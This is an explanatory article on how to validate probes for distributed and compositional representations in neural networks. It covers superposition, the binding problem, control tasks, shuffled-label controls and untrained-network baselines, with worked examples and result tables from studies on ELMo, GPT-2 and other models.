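# Validating probes for distributed and compositional representations in trained neural networks

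## Information spread over many units, and what it means to find it

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal activity of a larger, already trained neural network. The first probing studies appeared around 2015, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent. Probes are easy to build, but their scores are much harder to interpret, since a probe can succeed because of what the network has learned, because the probe itself has learned a great deal, or because the data makes the property easy to guess.

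A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units that each output one number. The list of a layer's outputs for a given input is its activation vector. A language model processes text as tokens (roughly, words), and each layer produces one activation vector per token. A layer of four units might produce (0.2, 0, 1.7, 0.4) for "cats"; real layers often have thousands of units. Later layers work from these vectors, so if the network represents the fact that "cats" is a noun, the numbers must encode it, though often no single number does.

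### Local and distributed codes

The classic account of local and distributed representations is *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). A local representation gives each entity its own unit, while a distributed representation uses a pattern over many units for each entity, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities.

Suppose a layer has four units, each either on (1) or off (0). A local code has room for four items: the chimpanzee could be (1, 0, 0, 0), the gorilla (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on until the units run out. Here is a distributed code that fits eight items into the same four units:

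| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gorilla | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibbon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Orangutan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spoon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hammer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Saw | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chisel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit 1 is on for three of the four apes, and also for the spoon. Guessing "ape" whenever unit 1 is on, and "tool" otherwise, gets six of the eight items right, and the other units do no better. An experimenter who inspected the units one at a time would conclude that the layer holds four mediocre ape detectors. Yet the sum of the four units separates apes from tools perfectly, since it is 3 for every ape and 1 for every tool.

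One advantage of such codes is that they generalise. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network learning that chimpanzees like onions, which changes the weights on the connections from the active units. In the code above, suppose the weights to a "likes onions" unit become one third of the chimpanzee pattern, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). The unit's response to any item is the sum of the weights from that item's active units: 1 for the chimpanzee, at most 1/3 for a tool, and 2/3 for the gorilla, even though the network was not trained on the gorilla. In a local code, the response to the gorilla would be 0.

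Distributed codes can also be very efficient. Suppose the units must encode a point in a k-dimensional space, such as the position and orientation of an edge, and each unit responds to one zone of that space. If the zones are small and do not overlap (a local code), accuracy grows only with the kth root of the number of units n. Hinton and colleagues showed that with large overlapping zones of radius r, accuracy grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1), so doubling the radius in a six-dimensional space makes the code 32 times as accurate. Each unit is less specific, but the combination of active units locates the point precisely. This works only when few points are present at once, because in a crowded space the same pattern of activity fits many different sets of points.

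The word "distributed" covers two competing strategies, as the informal note *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) argues with the example of coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen objects, so a local code needs sixteen units. A code with one unit per colour and one per shape needs only eight, and represents a red square by switching on "red" and "square"; Olah calls this composition. Numbering the objects in binary takes only four units, which is superposition at its most extreme, but then for most colours and shapes, no weighted sum of the four units picks out the right objects. The strategies compete for capacity because m on/off units can hold only m features if the features may combine freely, but up to 2^m items if no two items ever occur together.

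### Features as directions

Reading "ape" off the four-unit layer took a weighted sum, with weights (1, 1, 1, 1). Such a set of weights is also a direction in the space of activation vectors, and much current work rests on the idea that networks represent properties as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, called a representation linear if each feature (a property of the input that the network represents) has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The linear representation hypothesis holds that trained networks work this way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

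h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d,

where h(x) is the activation vector for the input x, ρ_j(x) is the value of feature j on that input, and w_j is the direction of feature j. The best-known example comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". Only the last step, from feature values to activation vector, has to be linear. Whether a text is in French can depend on its letters in as tangled a way as one likes.

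The hypothesis can mean that a direction is the best description of every concept in the network (the strong reading) or of some concepts (the weak reading). Barez and colleagues find that the success of linear probes across many models supports the weak reading. They also find substantial evidence against the strong reading, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right.

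If features are directions, a layer might seem to have room for only as many features as it has dimensions, since no more directions than that can stand at right angles to each other. Superposition gets round the limit by letting directions overlap. Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to do by hand. Put three directions in a plane, 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

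The dot product of a feature's direction with the activation vector (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) gives a reading of that feature. Any two of the three directions have dot product −1/2. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The two wrong readings are interference, which occurs because the directions of the absent features overlap with the direction of feature 1. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the wrong readings and leaves the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 are both present with value 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the ReLU leaves each present feature at half strength. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as for an empty input, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the activation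 vector.

Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training alone can produce it. They trained very small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

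How far this carries over to large networks is an open question. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy models, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Single units in these models often respond to several unrelated things, but this is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because it can also happen without superposition. For example, Shi and colleagues rotate a code with two features on perpendicular directions by 45°. Every unit then responds to both features, though the directions are still perpendicular.

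### The binding problem

Suppose a layer represented a sentence by adding up vectors for its words, with "cats" as (2, 0, 1), "chase" as (0, 1, 1) and "dogs" as (1, 3, 0). Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would both get the vector (3, 4, 2). A probe could learn from such sums whether a sentence mentions cats, but no probe, however powerful, could learn who does the chasing, because the two sentences have the same vector.

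The binding problem arises when a code records the parts of an input but not which parts belong together. Hinton and colleagues illustrate it with dots on a plane, where one group of units encodes horizontal position and another encodes vertical position. Two dots activate two units in each group, and the same units are active whether the dots are at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) or at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁).

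A similar problem arises even when only one dot appears. Suppose a unit should respond to (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), but not to the mixed positions (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). It adds up the weights from the active units and responds if the total exceeds a threshold θ. The weights are a₁ and a₂ from the two horizontal units, and b₁ and b₂ from the two vertical ones. Responding to the first two positions requires a₁ + b₁ > θ and a₂ + b₂ > θ, so the four weights must sum to more than 2θ. Not responding to the mixed positions requires a₁ + b₂ ≤ θ and a₂ + b₁ ≤ θ, so the same four weights must sum to at most 2θ. No weights satisfy both requirements. A linear probe on these units has the same limitation, so it can read each coordinate perfectly and still fail on the combination. A more powerful probe could compute the combination itself, but then its success would not clearly show that the network had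 done so.

One remedy is to give every combination its own unit, but like other local codes, this takes many units. Hinton and colleagues also describe a remedy that needs fewer. One group of units represents the agent and another represents the patient (the one acted on), so the pattern for chimpanzees goes in the agent group and the pattern for onions goes in the patient group. Each group is a role, and the item in it is the filler. A compositional representation is a code that builds the whole systematically from its parts and their arrangement. Tensor products, covered in a later section, give a general recipe for such codes. A trained network may bind items in a way that is harder to interpret. *Relational Composition* (2024) points to "ID" vectors, which refer to an item without describing it, so a search for directions with a recognisable meaning could miss them.

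### What a probe is

The linear probe in its usual form goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. For a property with D possible values, it computes

softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the activation vector, W is a table of weights with one row per value, and b holds one constant per value. Each row gives a score for its value, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. On the four-unit layer above, let the row for "ape" be (2, 2, 2, 2) with constant −4, and let everything for "tool" be zero. The chimpanzee's scores are then 2 and 0, and the probe gives "ape" a probability of e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88. For the spoon the scores are −2 and 0, and the probability falls to about 0.12.

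Running a probe takes four steps.

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing done with the probe can change its weights.
2. Feed it inputs with known labels, such as words with their parts of speech, and store the activation vector of the chosen layer with each label.
3. Fit W and b on one portion of these pairs, by minimising the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.
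4. Score the probe on pairs that played no part in the fitting.

The held-out test matters because activation vectors can be very long. The early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier that Alain and Bengio studied, produce a few million numbers per picture, and a probe with that many weights can memorise its training examples.

Alain and Bengio ran linear probes on successive layers of ResNet-50, another image classifier, to identify the object in the picture. The error fell at nearly every step, from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last layer they probed. Each layer computes its output from the previous one, so it can lose information about the input but cannot add any. The error falls because the information about the object becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of the image file. The printout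 contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone standing near the lion.

A probe's score depends on the probe g, the network f, the data D_O used to train the network, and the data D_P used to train and test the probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, therefore writes it as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). He gives the example of a score of 87.8, which nobody can call high or low without something to compare it with.

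### Three claims that a score may support

People who report a high probe score tend to conflate three claims: that the property can be decoded from the layer, that the network encodes it in a particular form, and that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, but probing papers conflate these three most often.

A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe can predict it from activations not used to train the probe. A held-out test measures this directly, but crediting the network with the result also requires ruling out other explanations. Control tasks (the same inputs with random labels) check whether the probe's own power could explain the score, and untrained networks and the raw input provide further comparisons. A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that this kind of probe cannot read. Shi and colleagues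 give an example in which two independent features, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear probe for f₁ explains half of the variance in f₁, however small p is. A decoder that applies a ReLU to h explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of that variance, which is 99% when p is 0.01.

Claims about the form of a representation are stronger, such as the claim that a network has a direction for "red" or that it keeps agent and patient apart. Olah's coloured shapes show why a good probe is not enough to establish them. In the local code, which has one unit for each pair of colour and shape, a linear probe can detect "red" without error by putting weight on all the units for red objects, even though no unit represents red separately. Leaving every red triangle out of the probe's training data and then testing on red triangles can distinguish this code from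 the compositional one, which has separate units for colour and shape. In the compositional code, the probe succeeds because it has learned to put weight on the "red" unit from red squares and circles. In the local code, it fails because the unit for red triangles was never on during training, so the probe learned nothing about it. Tests of role and filler structure examine the same sort of question in trained networks, and sparse autoencoders look for directions without labels by trying to reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of them.

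The workflow above does not test whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The network's output plays no part in fitting or scoring the probe, which Belinkov regards as a main limitation of the method. For example, one unit in a layer might record sentence length while every connection leading out of it has weight zero. A probe on the layer could then read sentence length perfectly, even though the unit has no effect on the network's output. Evidence of use has to come from interventions, in which an experimenter changes the activations and checks whether the output changes. A poor probe score does not rule out use either, since, as Shi and colleagues note, a later layer can use a feature without recovering its value accurately.

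## How much of a probe's score the probe itself can supply

A linear probe looks too simple to learn much on its own, but in a space with enough dimensions it can fit almost any set of labels. Thomas Cover worked out the numbers in 1965, in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*. He took N points in d dimensions, gave each point one of two labels, and counted how many of the 2^N possible labellings a flat boundary can separate without error. As long as the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space), the count does not depend on where they lie. It is

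2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For three points in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points it gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that give opposite corners the same label, which is the pattern that defeated the linear probe in the binding problem.

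When N is at most d + 1, the sum equals 2^N, so a flat boundary can produce every labelling. Many language models have layers of 4,096 units. A linear probe on such a layer can fit any labelling of 2,000 activation vectors in general position, even one chosen by coin flips. The share of labellings it can fit falls to one half only at 8,194 vectors. A probe with 45 labels instead of two can also fit any labelling of the 2,000 vectors, because each row of its weight matrix has 4,096 free weights and only 2,000 equations to satisfy. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence about the network.

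Testing on held-out data prevents memorization from raising a probe's score if the test items are unrelated to the training items. A probe may fit all 2,000 coin-flip labels in its training set, but the test labels are independent of them, so it will get about half of the test labels right however large it is.

Words are different because texts repeat them. Linguists distinguish a word type, such as "cats", from its tokens, the individual occurrences in a text. If a probe can recognise the type "cats" from an activation vector, it can memorise that "cats" is a noun and label every later token correctly, even if nothing in the network distinguishes nouns from verbs. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives a toy example in which a network produces only two symbols for three parts of speech, so the symbols cannot separate all three. If the vectors also reveal which word is present,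 a probe can memorise each word's part of speech and score well, even though the network never made the missing distinction.

### How to build a control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way by giving it a task that it can only solve by memorising. Their procedure for part-of-speech tagging is as follows.

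1. List all the word types in the corpus.
2. For each type, draw one tag at random from the 45 real tags, with common tags more likely than rare ones, in the same proportions as in the real data.
3. Give every token the tag of its type, whatever sentence it appears in.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activation vectors with these new tags, and test it on the same held-out sentences.
5. Subtract the control accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the selectivity.

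A draw for four words might look like this:

| Word type | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | verb |
| cats | noun | determiner |
| dogs | noun | verb |
| chase | verb or noun, depending on the sentence | noun |

The control tags for "the cats chase the dogs" are then verb, determiner, noun, verb, verb. "Cats" and "dogs" have different control tags, so information about what nouns have in common doesn't help the probe, which has to learn each word's tag separately. It can only guess the tag of a word missing from its training data, and this limits its accuracy. If 97% of the test tokens belong to types that occur in training, and guessing gets 10% of the others right, the maximum accuracy is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.1, or 97.3%.

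Hewitt and Liang's second task is dependency edge prediction. In a dependency analysis, each word attaches to a head, the word that governs it. In "cats chase dogs", both "cats" and "dogs" attach to "chase". The probe has to pick the position of each word's head. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. Suppose "cats" draws "last", "dogs" draws "first", and "chase" and "today" both draw "self". In "cats chase dogs today", the correct answers are positions 4, 2, 1 and 4. Random positions would not work as control labels, because a word with the label "position 9" would have nowhere to attach in a five-word sentence.

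The simplest probe for this task is bilinear. It gives each candidate head j for word i the score h_jᵀAh_i, where h_i and h_j are the activation vectors of the two words and A is a matrix of learned weights, and then applies a softmax to the scores. The probe scores each pair of words separately, so it can find the first word of a sentence only if the activation vectors encode some information about position. Even the control task therefore depends partly on what the network encodes.

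### How much probes memorised from ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo builds a vector for each word from its letters and passes it through two recurrent layers, which take account of the rest of the sentence. The main experiments used the first of these layers. Alongside linear and bilinear probes, Hewitt and Liang trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which put one or two hidden layers of ReLU units between the activation vector and the output. By default a hidden layer had 1,000 units. The training data was 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English with hand-made grammatical annotation. The results, in per cent, were:

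| Setting | Probe | Tagging: real | Control | Selectivity | Edges: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear / bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Default | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Default | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dropout 0.4 | Linear / bilinear | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
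| Dropout 0.4 | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Dropout 0.4 | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Tuned for selectivity | Linear / bilinear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Tuned for selectivity | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Tuned for selectivity | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

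The default linear probe and the one-layer MLP score almost the same on real tags, but the MLP scores more than 21 points higher on random tags. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units can learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo itself sorts words into parts of speech. The linear probe also memorises a good deal. This is presumably easier because a small number of very common words make up most of any text, so a probe that learns their tags gets most tokens right.

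On dependency edges, the one-layer MLP did slightly better with random labels than with real ones. In their text, Hewitt and Liang report a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe without regularisation (measures to restrain the probe) and 1.3 for the two-layer MLP, but both figures come from the dropout row. The default values are 6.6 and 1.9, respectively. This weakens the case for bilinear probes somewhat, because their advantage on edges is modest without dropout.

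Hewitt and Liang then tried six ways to constrain the probes. For tagging, shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked best. It lowered the one-layer MLP's score by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task. This makes sense because ten numbers are enough to separate 45 tags but leave little room to encode the identities of thousands of words. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, which also forces everything through ten numbers, raised its selectivity to 33.0.

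Training on about 10% or 1% of the data also raised selectivity in tagging. A general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions, so reducing the data hurts memorising first. On dependency edges, however, less data also badly hurt accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better there. It raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, but Hewitt and Liang had to find the right penalty by trial.

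Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, but it mostly failed on MLPs. It sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step. In tagging, the two-layer MLP memorised more with 40% dropout than without. Perhaps this is because word identity is distributed across many units, so a probe can still recognise the word from those that remain. Early stopping made little difference in tagging, though it helped MLPs on dependency edges. Both methods are standard ways to reduce the gap between training and test accuracy, but memorising words creates no such gap when the test sentences contain the same words.

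The linear and MLP probes also made different mistakes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but they often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name into a category that ELMo had not itself represented. On dependency edges, though, the two-layer MLP remained the most accurate probe even after tuning, with 92.8% against 91.0% for the bilinear probe, so a bilinear probe may miss some of the syntactic information in ELMo.

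### The reversal between ELMo's layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Selectivity points the other way:

| Activation vectors | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random recurrent layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
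| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe is 0.6 points less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1, but 5.4 points more selective. Layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can recognise individual words more easily there and use them as clues to the tag. That could explain layer 1's small lead in accuracy. It could also explain why an MLP tags slightly better from random recurrent layers (an untrained baseline of the kind covered in the next section) than from layer 2.

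This is only a possible explanation, and Stanford NLP says the result reopens the question without settling it. The pattern is also less general than Hewitt and Liang claim. They write that probes on layer 2 are more selective than probes on layer 1 for both tasks and every type of probe, but they report that the bilinear probe for dependency edges has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Its accuracy also falls, from 89.7% on layer 1 to 84.5% on layer 2.

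### What the network contributes to the control score

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) report a result in *Probing via Prompting* that does not fit this description. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier, using the small version of GPT-2, a 12-layer language model from 2019. Their prompting probe feeds GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question. GPT-2 then predicts the next token from a set of special tokens that stand for the tags, and that prediction is the answer. Training leaves GPT-2's weights frozen and adjusts only a prefix, which for tagging consists of 200 artificial tokens in front of the input.

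Li and colleagues ran all three probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Trained: real tags | Trained: control tags | Selectivity | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

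Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three probes because it learns the random tags best. But when the network's weights are random, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which would get 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control task, so its own capacity can explain little of its score. Control accuracy also dropped for all three probes when the weights were random, which should not have happened if the probe alone supplied the control score.

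I think the objection is correct. To memorise a list of words, the probe has to store the list and recognise each word from its activation vector. The random draw guarantees that the network does not already contain the list, but words may still be easier to recognise in some networks than in others.

ELMo's figures already showed this, though in the opposite direction. The linear probe's control accuracy was 75.7% with random recurrent layers, compared with 71.2% on the trained layer 1. The directions probably differ because the random version of ELMo kept its trained, letter-based word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset every weight in GPT-2.

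Prompting adds a prefix that changes the network's activations, so GPT-2's own computation becomes part of the probe. This may be why prompting does so well on a trained network and so badly on a random one. But control accuracy also fell by 13 points for the linear probe and 24 for the MLP, which only read activations.

Selectivity is still useful for comparing probes on the same activation vectors. Because the vectors are the same, the gap between 71.2% and 92.8% on ELMo reflects how much more the MLP can memorise. When the probe stays the same and the layer changes, the control score mostly reflects how easily the probe can recognise words in each layer. A comparison that changes both the probe and the layer is hard to interpret.

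Selectivity also doesn't measure how much of a probe's score comes from the network rather than from memorisation. Suppose 10% of tokens have a different tag from the usual one for their word, as "chase" does in "the chase". A probe that has perfectly memorised each word's usual tag scores 90% on the real task and 100% on the control task, so its selectivity is −10. Another probe that reads the tag perfectly from context, but has the capacity to memorise every word, scores 100% on both tasks. Its selectivity is 0, although none of its score on the real task came from memorising.

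Selectivity is sometimes negative in practice. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two sizes of Pythia, a family of language models from 2023, at 19 points during the models' training. Selectivity was negative throughout for the distance between a word and its head and for the number of steps from a word to the root of the sentence. Both properties depend heavily on context, whereas a control label depends only on the word, which is easy to read from Pythia's activations. Selectivity on both tasks still rose steadily as Pythia trained, while control scores hardly changed, so the probes were picking up something the network had learned.

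Applying memorisation to the real labels shows more directly what it could achieve. Wang and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement, where the probe predicts whether the coming verb is singular or plural. Guessing the label that usually goes with the last word before the verb gets 84.7% right, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common label. Description length, covered in a later section, instead measures how much the probe has to learn.

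### Labels shuffled item by item

Many recent papers use the term "control task" for shuffling labels across individual items, which does not measure memorisation. Two occurrences of the same word can then get different random labels. Barez and colleagues describe the method as random labels for inputs, without the condition that every token of a word type must share a label. The control task depends on that condition. Without it, nothing the probe learns in training carries over to the test items, so almost any probe will score at chance, whatever its size, and subtracting the control score amounts to subtracting chance.

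Shuffled labels can still reveal certain errors. If a researcher has accidentally trained the probe on test items, or used the test labels to choose which units to examine, the probe may score above chance on labels it should be unable to predict. Shuffled labels can also show a probe's capacity through its accuracy on the training data, which is what Cover's count concerns. But a chance score on held-out items is not evidence that the probe lacks the capacity to memorise.

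In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained linear probes to read the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions from the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 2025 vision-language model. As a control, they gave each question a random letter from A to D. At the point where the model produces its answer, the probes scored more than 25 points higher on real labels than on random ones. Zhang and colleagues take this gap to rule out probe capacity alone as an explanation. Yet each activation vector had 2,048 numbers, so by Cover's result the probe could have fitted any labelling of all 191 questions, provided the vectors were in general position. The control score was low because each question had its own random label, so a much more powerful probe would also have scored low.

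The control labels also had different proportions from the real ones. All four letters were equally likely in the control task, but 71 of the 191 real answers were A, so a probe that always predicts A would get 37% on the real task and about 25% on the control task. Its selectivity would be about 12 points even though it ignores the representation. Hewitt and Liang avoided this by drawing control tags in the same proportions as the real tags.

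Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, shuffled the correct labels for images shown to LLaVA-NEXT, another model for images and text. With four possible spatial relations, their linear probes scored between 22.5% and 25.4%, which is about chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a more thorough version, with ten shuffles of whole label sequences for each task, architecture and layer.

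In *Refit the Probe*, average control accuracy on a two-label task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes on the real labels got nearly everything right. These results help check the experimental set-up, but they don't show how much the probes could have memorised.

Random-label checks also miss shortcuts in the data. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from 2025, to tell 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions. The best probe was right 99.75% of the time, and a probe with random labels was right 48.75% of the time. But a classifier that saw only which words each question contained got 96%, so the gap between the two probes isn't strong evidence that the model represents the difference between reasoning and recall. Maths problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, and shuffling the labels breaks the link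 between vocabulary and labels along with every other link.

A better control keeps any structure the probe might use. In tagging, this is the identity of the word, but in other tasks it can be something else that recurs in both training and test data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to positions in a text. Its probes separate activation vectors that lead to success on a task from those that lead to failure, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Success is more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position.

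One control therefore gives all vectors at the same position the same random label, which is Hewitt and Liang's method with positions in place of word types. Another shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, so every position keeps its success rate but nothing else predicts the label. Probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so they were using more than position.

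Researchers can also prevent memorisation, rather than measure it, by making sure that no word occurs in both the training and the test data. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, where they probed Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. They argue that this makes control tasks unnecessary, since memorised words don't help when every test word is new. A control task would not work on such data anyway. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, probes predicted how common short sequences of tokens are, and no sequence occurred in both the training and the test data. The control probes did worse than predicting the average, so selectivity came out higher than the score on the real task.

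Datta and colleagues are right about whole words, but their further claim that memorisation is structurally impossible for words of several tokens seems too strong. Test words can share tokens with training words, so a probe could learn how many times "p" occurs in each common token and add the counts, if the activation vector at the end of the word encodes which tokens came before. Their single-token experiments avoid this problem because no token occurs in both training and test data. Splitting by word also has a drawback for part-of-speech tagging. English has only a handful of determiners, and training a probe on some of them and testing it on the rest would provide little evidence about how a network handles ordinary text.

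## Comparisons with untrained networks and with the input alone

Keeping test words out of a probe's training data stops it from memorising them, but the probe may still succeed because of information in the text rather than anything the network learned. Two comparisons help to distinguish these explanations: running the same probe on a network with random weights, and predicting the property directly from simple features of the text, such as word counts.

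### Why random weights keep the input readable

A layer with random weights loses little of the information in its input, even though it has learned nothing. Suppose it multiplies its input x by a matrix R with k rows, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k. The outputs for two inputs x and y then differ by R(x − y). On average, the squared length of this difference equals that of x − y, with a typical relative error of √(2/k). For k = 1,000, the error is about 4.5%, so the distance itself changes by only about 2%. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a layer can roughly preserve all the distances among N points with a number of units that grows only with the logarithm of N.

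If R is a random square matrix, it almost certainly has an inverse, so a linear probe can do as well on Rx as on x. A probe with weights (R⁻¹)ᵀw on Rx gives exactly the same scores as a probe with weights w on x.

A random layer with a ReLU still roughly preserves distances and angles with high probability, according to the tutorial *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (2021). *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) showed that each layer shrinks the distance between two inputs more when the angle between them is small. Giryes and Sapiro proved in *On the Stability of Deep Networks* (2014) that the original input can still be recovered stably from the features of a random network. *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) suggests that this partly explains why image classifiers built on untrained networks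 had done surprisingly well.

In a random recurrent network, the activation vector for "chase" in "cats chase dogs" depends on both "cats" and "chase". A probe that can recognise both words from this vector may learn that "chase" is usually a verb after a plural noun, although the network has learned nothing about verbs.

### How the amount of probe data changes the comparison

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared probes on trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with probes on LSTMs that kept their random starting weights. They trained the LSTMs on several tasks, including language modelling and translation. The probes were MLPs with 1,000 hidden units. They were tested on part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 tags, and CCG supertagging, which has 1,327 tags that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The full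 dataset for each tagging task had about 50,000 sentences, and Zhang and Bowman also trained the probes on 10% and 1% of the training sentences.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The untrained figures come from the first layer of one random network, and the trained figures come from the better layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The third column shows the accuracy of always guessing a word's most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

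| Task | Probe data | Most frequent tag | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 3.2 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 5.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

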